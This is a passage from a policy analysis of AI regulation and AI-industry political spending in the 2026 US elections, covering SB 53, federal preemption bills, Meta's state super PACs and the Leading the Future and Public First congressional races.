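Nobody has shown that SB 53 delays AI development. The industry could fairly argue that even a short delay matters when two countries are close, and that China's government can relax its rules whenever it likes, but both points apply only to laws that cause delay. They would be much stronger arguments against a law that limited how fast companies could develop AI.

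### A single national rule

People who make the patchwork argument usually call for Congress to set one standard. Mowshowitz thought Leading the Future's backers wanted "a law that says we aren't allowed to pass any laws". That is consistent with his view that rules like the RAISE Act's would be better at the federal level, since a bare ban would remove state rules without putting federal safety rules in their place.

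His description fits the first attempts at preemption after the Senate rejected the moratorium in July 2025. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The order contained no safety rules to replace the state laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override parts of laws like Colorado's. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes these steps and notes that none was a statute. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws.

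Reports conflict on how hard the administration fought state AI laws. The Associated Press reported in June 2026 that the administration had shown no sign of taking a state to court, but Broadband Breakfast says the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's law. Colorado replaced that law in May, before any court had ruled.

Congress has moved closer to a real national standard. In June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a House draft that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Baeza Garcia traces to a broader proposal called the Great American AI Act (*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would require risk plans, incident reports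 and independent audits, with duties that depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In return, states could not impose new duties on developers in those areas, but they could still regulate how people use AI and protect children.

Mowshowitz's phrase does not fit this bill. Its audits would require more of developers than SB 53 does, but it had not become law by December 2026. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared House committees over the summer had reached the floor by mid-September.

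In November, Trahan proposed changing the bill to "floor preemption", under which states could keep any law more protective than the federal one. This would please the states but do little for companies that want one rule, since each state could still add its own requirements. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Smith and colleagues (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think a federal standard is possible but expect the patchwork of state laws to continue.

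### Where Mowshowitz agrees with the industry

Mowshowitz agrees with Ball, and largely with Andreessen Horowitz, in disliking use-by-use laws such as Colorado's. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, campaigned to amend the law after signing it, and the amended version he signed in May 2026 mainly requires companies to give people notice. EPIC complained that the amended version removed important safety and testing requirements. The industry's objections to the original law therefore had support well beyond the industry, including from Mowshowitz, who wanted stricter rules for frontier models.

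He also opposes state bans on AI therapy. In 2025, Nevada and Illinois passed laws that reserve therapy for licensed professionals, and Nevada's law forbids developers from claiming their systems can provide mental health care. Ball asked what a chatbot should do when a lonely user asks for help with a bad mood, and compared the laws to a protection racket for therapists. Mowshowitz called the bans "deeply stupid" and thought they did more harm than good, though he doubted that any state would prosecute a company because its chatbot had suggested going for a walk. He would allow AI therapy and require clear disclosure.

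## What did Meta's money achieve in the 2026 elections?

Meta committed at least $65 million to the 2026 state elections and had taken back $25 million by the end of August. The candidate it spent the most on in the Texas primaries lost, and so did three of the four it backed for the Illinois House. AI super PACs funded by other donors did poorly in the closest races for Congress. It is much harder to tell whether any of this money changed how legislators treat AI.

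### Meta's four committees

Anastasakos (2026), drawing on New York Times reporting, writes in *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* that Meta gave $45 million to the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million to the California committee. Meta also lists two smaller committees on its website. Forge the Future Project backed Republicans in Texas, and Making Our Tomorrow backed Democrats in Illinois.

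Each of the smaller committees told the Internal Revenue Service that it received $2.75 million in the first three months of 2026. In that period, Forge the Future spent $1.36 million (ProPublica, *Forge the Future Project*) and the other committee spent $694,332 (ProPublica, *Making Our Tomorrow*). The two larger gifts alone total $65 million, so this money appears to be additional. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported in June that Meta and Google were also backing another super PAC in California's legislative races.

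Meta had more at stake in these states than rules for AI models. It owns data centre campuses in Texas, where officials disagree about whether to regulate data centre construction, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Illinois legislators were about to consider a tax on social media platforms, a two-year halt to tax incentives for data centres, and limits on the algorithms that children encounter.

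### Primaries in Texas and Illinois

Waltens, an editor at the news site Texas Scorecard, found in state filings that Forge the Future spent more than $1.2 million before the Republican primary on 3 March. The money paid for digital advertisements, mail and phone calls, and nearly all of it went through one Virginia consulting firm. The committee spent about $495,000 supporting Kelly Hancock, the acting comptroller, who runs the state's finances. Hancock's advertisement praised his efforts to keep taxes low and improve education, according to a Houston Chronicle report quoted on the blog The Weaker Party (2026). The advertisement did not mention AI or data centres.

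State filings reproduced in Follow the Money IL's *Making Our Tomorrow* show that Meta's Illinois committee received a single gift of $750,000 from Meta on 12 February and had spent $561,032 by 9 March, about a week before the primary. Brian Rice, one of the two Meta vice presidents who run the California committee, also chairs this one. The only breakdown by candidate comes from an automated news summary, Rallies' *Meta Pours $750K into Illinois Primaries Ahead of Social Media Tax Vote*, and covers just the first $340,000. The Illinois sums below are therefore less certain than the Texas ones and probably too low.

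| Candidate | Race | Spent by Meta's committee | Primary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly Hancock (R) | Texas comptroller | $495,000 | Lost |
| Trent Ashby (R) | Texas Senate | $194,000 | Won |
| David Cook (R) | Texas Senate | $174,000 | Won |
| Paul Kendrick (D) | Illinois House, 12th District | $142,000 | Won |
| Adam Braun (D) | Illinois House, 13th District | $106,000 | Lost |
| Aja Kearney (D) | Illinois House, 34th District | $49,000 | Lost |
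| Jaime Andrade (D) | Illinois House, 40th District | $43,000 | Lost |

The Texas committee spent roughly another $367,000 on a third Senate candidate and eight members of the state House who were seeking re-election.

Other things probably mattered more than Meta's money in several of these races. Don Huffines, who beat Hancock, had a late endorsement from Donald Trump. Click2Houston (2026) still called the result notable, because Hancock had been doing the job for several months and could campaign on his record. The departing representative endorsed Kendrick, who led his nearest rival by 48 percent to 23, according to The Illinoize's *Legislative Primary Results*. Cozen O'Connor Public Strategies' *Illinois Insights Special Edition* (2026) reports that Andrade, who had held his seat since 2013, lost to a community organiser by 11 points.

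In the 13th District, Meta's support for Braun gave an opponent something to attack. Demi Palecek's campaign complained that a "MAGA billionaire", meaning Zuckerberg, was helping Braun, according to The Chicagoland Journal. Palecek won with 42 percent in a crowded field, and Braun finished no better than third. Nobody has measured how many votes the complaint changed, but being known as Zuckerberg's candidate is a disadvantage in a Chicago Democratic primary.

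Winning would not necessarily have given Meta a reliable vote either. According to Rallies, several of the Illinois candidates Meta backed had publicly supported stricter rules for social media and data centres.

### California and the refunds

The California committee spent about $1.2 million to support Xavier Becerra, the Democratic nominee for governor. That is about 30 times the $39,200 Meta could have given his campaign directly for one election. A Democratic nominee for governor of California starts as a strong favourite, so the race is a poor test of what the money achieved.

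By then Meta had begun to withdraw. The American Technology Excellence Project sent back $22 million in two refunds in July and August, and the California committee sent back $3 million in August. Together they kept $40 million of the original $65 million. A Meta spokesperson told the New York Times that the refunds were part of "adjustments" and declined to explain them.

The $1.2 million for Becerra came out of that $40 million, but the spending in Texas and Illinois did not, because Meta funded its two smaller committees separately. The national committee reports state by state, so its total spending is hard to calculate.

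The refunds don't fit well with Mowshowitz's view that such a fund has most of its influence while the money is unspent. A company that believed this would have had good reason to leave the $25 million in place. But Meta can put the money back whenever it likes, and legislators know that.

### The races for Congress

Meta's four committees exist for state elections. The contest over Congress was mainly between Leading the Future and Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. According to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores.

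Bores ran in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. These figures add up to slightly more than Sledge's. Bores, Leading the Future's best-known target, came second to Micah Lasher. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry may have gained little from Bores's defeat.

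Leading the Future then became cautious, spending about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, by Stan's count, to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". In the same election, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

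The network launched with around $100 million and ended with just over $20 million in the bank. Its donors had also become less keen. Greg Brockman reportedly cancelled a planned $25 million gift, and in October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Public First had $63 million and won 10 of 17 congressional races. In Colorado, it spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent Gabe Evans, who lost to Manny Rutinel. It also spent $960,000 on Rhett Marques in an Alabama primary, but he went on to lose in November, according to White (2026) in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*.

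### Why win rates mislead

Fairshake, the crypto super PAC, said it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races in 2026, or about 92 percent. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) sorted the races by how close they were and counted Fairshake wins in all 74 where its candidate was a clear or likely favourite and in 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to losers. White, a critic of the industry, calls this a "back the winners" strategy, in which a committee rewards its friends and improves its record by giving small sums to people who will win anyway.

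The AI committees' results in Texas show how misleading a win rate can be. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists five Republican candidates for Congress whom super PACs on the industry's side spent about $2.2 million supporting. All five won in November. Super PACs on the safety side spent about $2.9 million on three candidates, and only the Democrat Colin Allred won. But at least one of the industry's five, Tom Sell, was running in a solidly Republican district, and the safety side's two losing candidates were Republicans in a year when Democrats took control of both chambers of Congress.

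Primaries are a fairer test in safe seats, and the industry had some success there. Leading the Future's Republican arm paid for nearly half of the advertising for Chris Gober, who won a crowded primary near Austin. It also helped two other Republicans win open primaries in Texas that March. All three candidates already agreed with the group about AI.

The national swing also makes the losses hard to interpret. Most Republicans backed by either AI camp lost in the closest races, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. Republicans faced the same hostile voters whether they had $1 million from Public First or from Leading the Future. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, partly credits anger about data centres for Democratic victories, and that anger would have hurt the industry's candidates in particular. The national results alone don't show how much of the effect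 came from that anger and how much from everything else voters disliked.

Few of the general election results are useful evidence of what AI money achieved. In late October, Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

### Can an opposing fund cancel out the industry's?

The Bores primary is the best test so far of Mowshowitz's idea that a smaller fund could mostly neutralise a larger one. Bores lost even though his defenders outspent his attackers by nearly two to one, which made this an easier test in one respect than Mowshowitz had in mind.

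This doesn't refute Mowshowitz. If both sides had spent far past the point where advertisements change minds, their money would roughly cancel out, and the result would depend on the candidates and their other supporters. Bores might then have lost by a similar margin without either fund. Testing this would require a good estimate of how he would have done without the money. But the result does show that a candidate can lose even if supporters offset the spending against him, and a legislator deciding whether to sponsor a bill cares mostly about winning elections.

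Bores thought the attack had backfired in another way. He told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Bores had lost and had reason to look for a consolation, but Lasher's own campaign on AI safety suggests that he had a point.

Nobody has tested the argument in Meta's races on anything like this scale. Public First spent its large sums on races for Congress, and the Illinois House candidates who beat Meta's choices won races where Meta had spent modestly. A fund to protect state legislators would have to watch thousands of seats, although it would need much less money for each.

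### Did the money frighten legislators?

Scholars disagree about how the money influences policy. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice told The Texas Tribune that because the industry has spent heavily and will presumably do so again, policymakers will probably listen to it and "may be afraid of making them angry". Mowshowitz holds a similar view. Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks the committees simply try to "elect kindred spirits", and added that new members may have little say over what Congress adopts.

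Both can be right, since a fund can support allies in one district and worry opponents in another. But spending more on safe allies gives opponents less reason to fear the fund.

Many legislators did not act afraid. They introduced more state AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. Illinois passed its frontier AI law almost unanimously a few months after Meta campaigned in the House primaries there. Scott Wiener came to regret accepting such a weak version of SB 53.

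La Shawn Ford is another example, though his case involves crypto money and a federal seat. As an Illinois state representative, he had supported bills to regulate both AI and crypto. Fortune (2026) reported that Fairshake spent nearly $2.5 million against him when he ran for Congress. At least four other groups spent money against him or for his opponents. He won the primary and then the seat.

Fairshake's reputation suffered most in Ohio. The committee had taken credit for Sherrod Brown's defeat there in 2024, but he won a Senate seat in 2026 even though the crypto industry spent $64 million to stop him. White concludes that legislators now have much less reason to be scared. But 2024 was a good year for Republicans and 2026 was a good year for Democrats, so Brown's win shows only that the money could not overcome a strong national swing.

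None of this rules out deterrence, because bills that nervous legislators never introduce and clauses they quietly drop leave no record. SB 53 lost its requirement for outside audits at around the time Meta announced the California committee, and fear of Meta's money could have contributed, along with ordinary lobbying. The total number of bills could also have risen even if the bills were weaker or legislators in marginal seats introduced fewer of them.

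A better test would follow individual legislators. If the money deters them, those facing difficult primaries should drop or soften their AI bills more often than colleagues in safe seats, and the gap should widen once a committee starts spending in their state. Texas will offer a first chance to test this, because its legislature next meets in 2027 and the leaders of both chambers have made data centres a priority.

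Mowshowitz's argument depends on public indifference to AI, which he expected to last a few years but which seems to have ended sooner. By the spring of 2026, polls showed that most voters were sceptical of AI, and most of the AI super PACs' advertisements in Texas congressional races avoided mentioning it. However, much of the anger was about data centres and jobs. A legislator can please those voters by opposing a data centre and still do what the industry wants on safety plans and audits, because few of those voters follow these issues.
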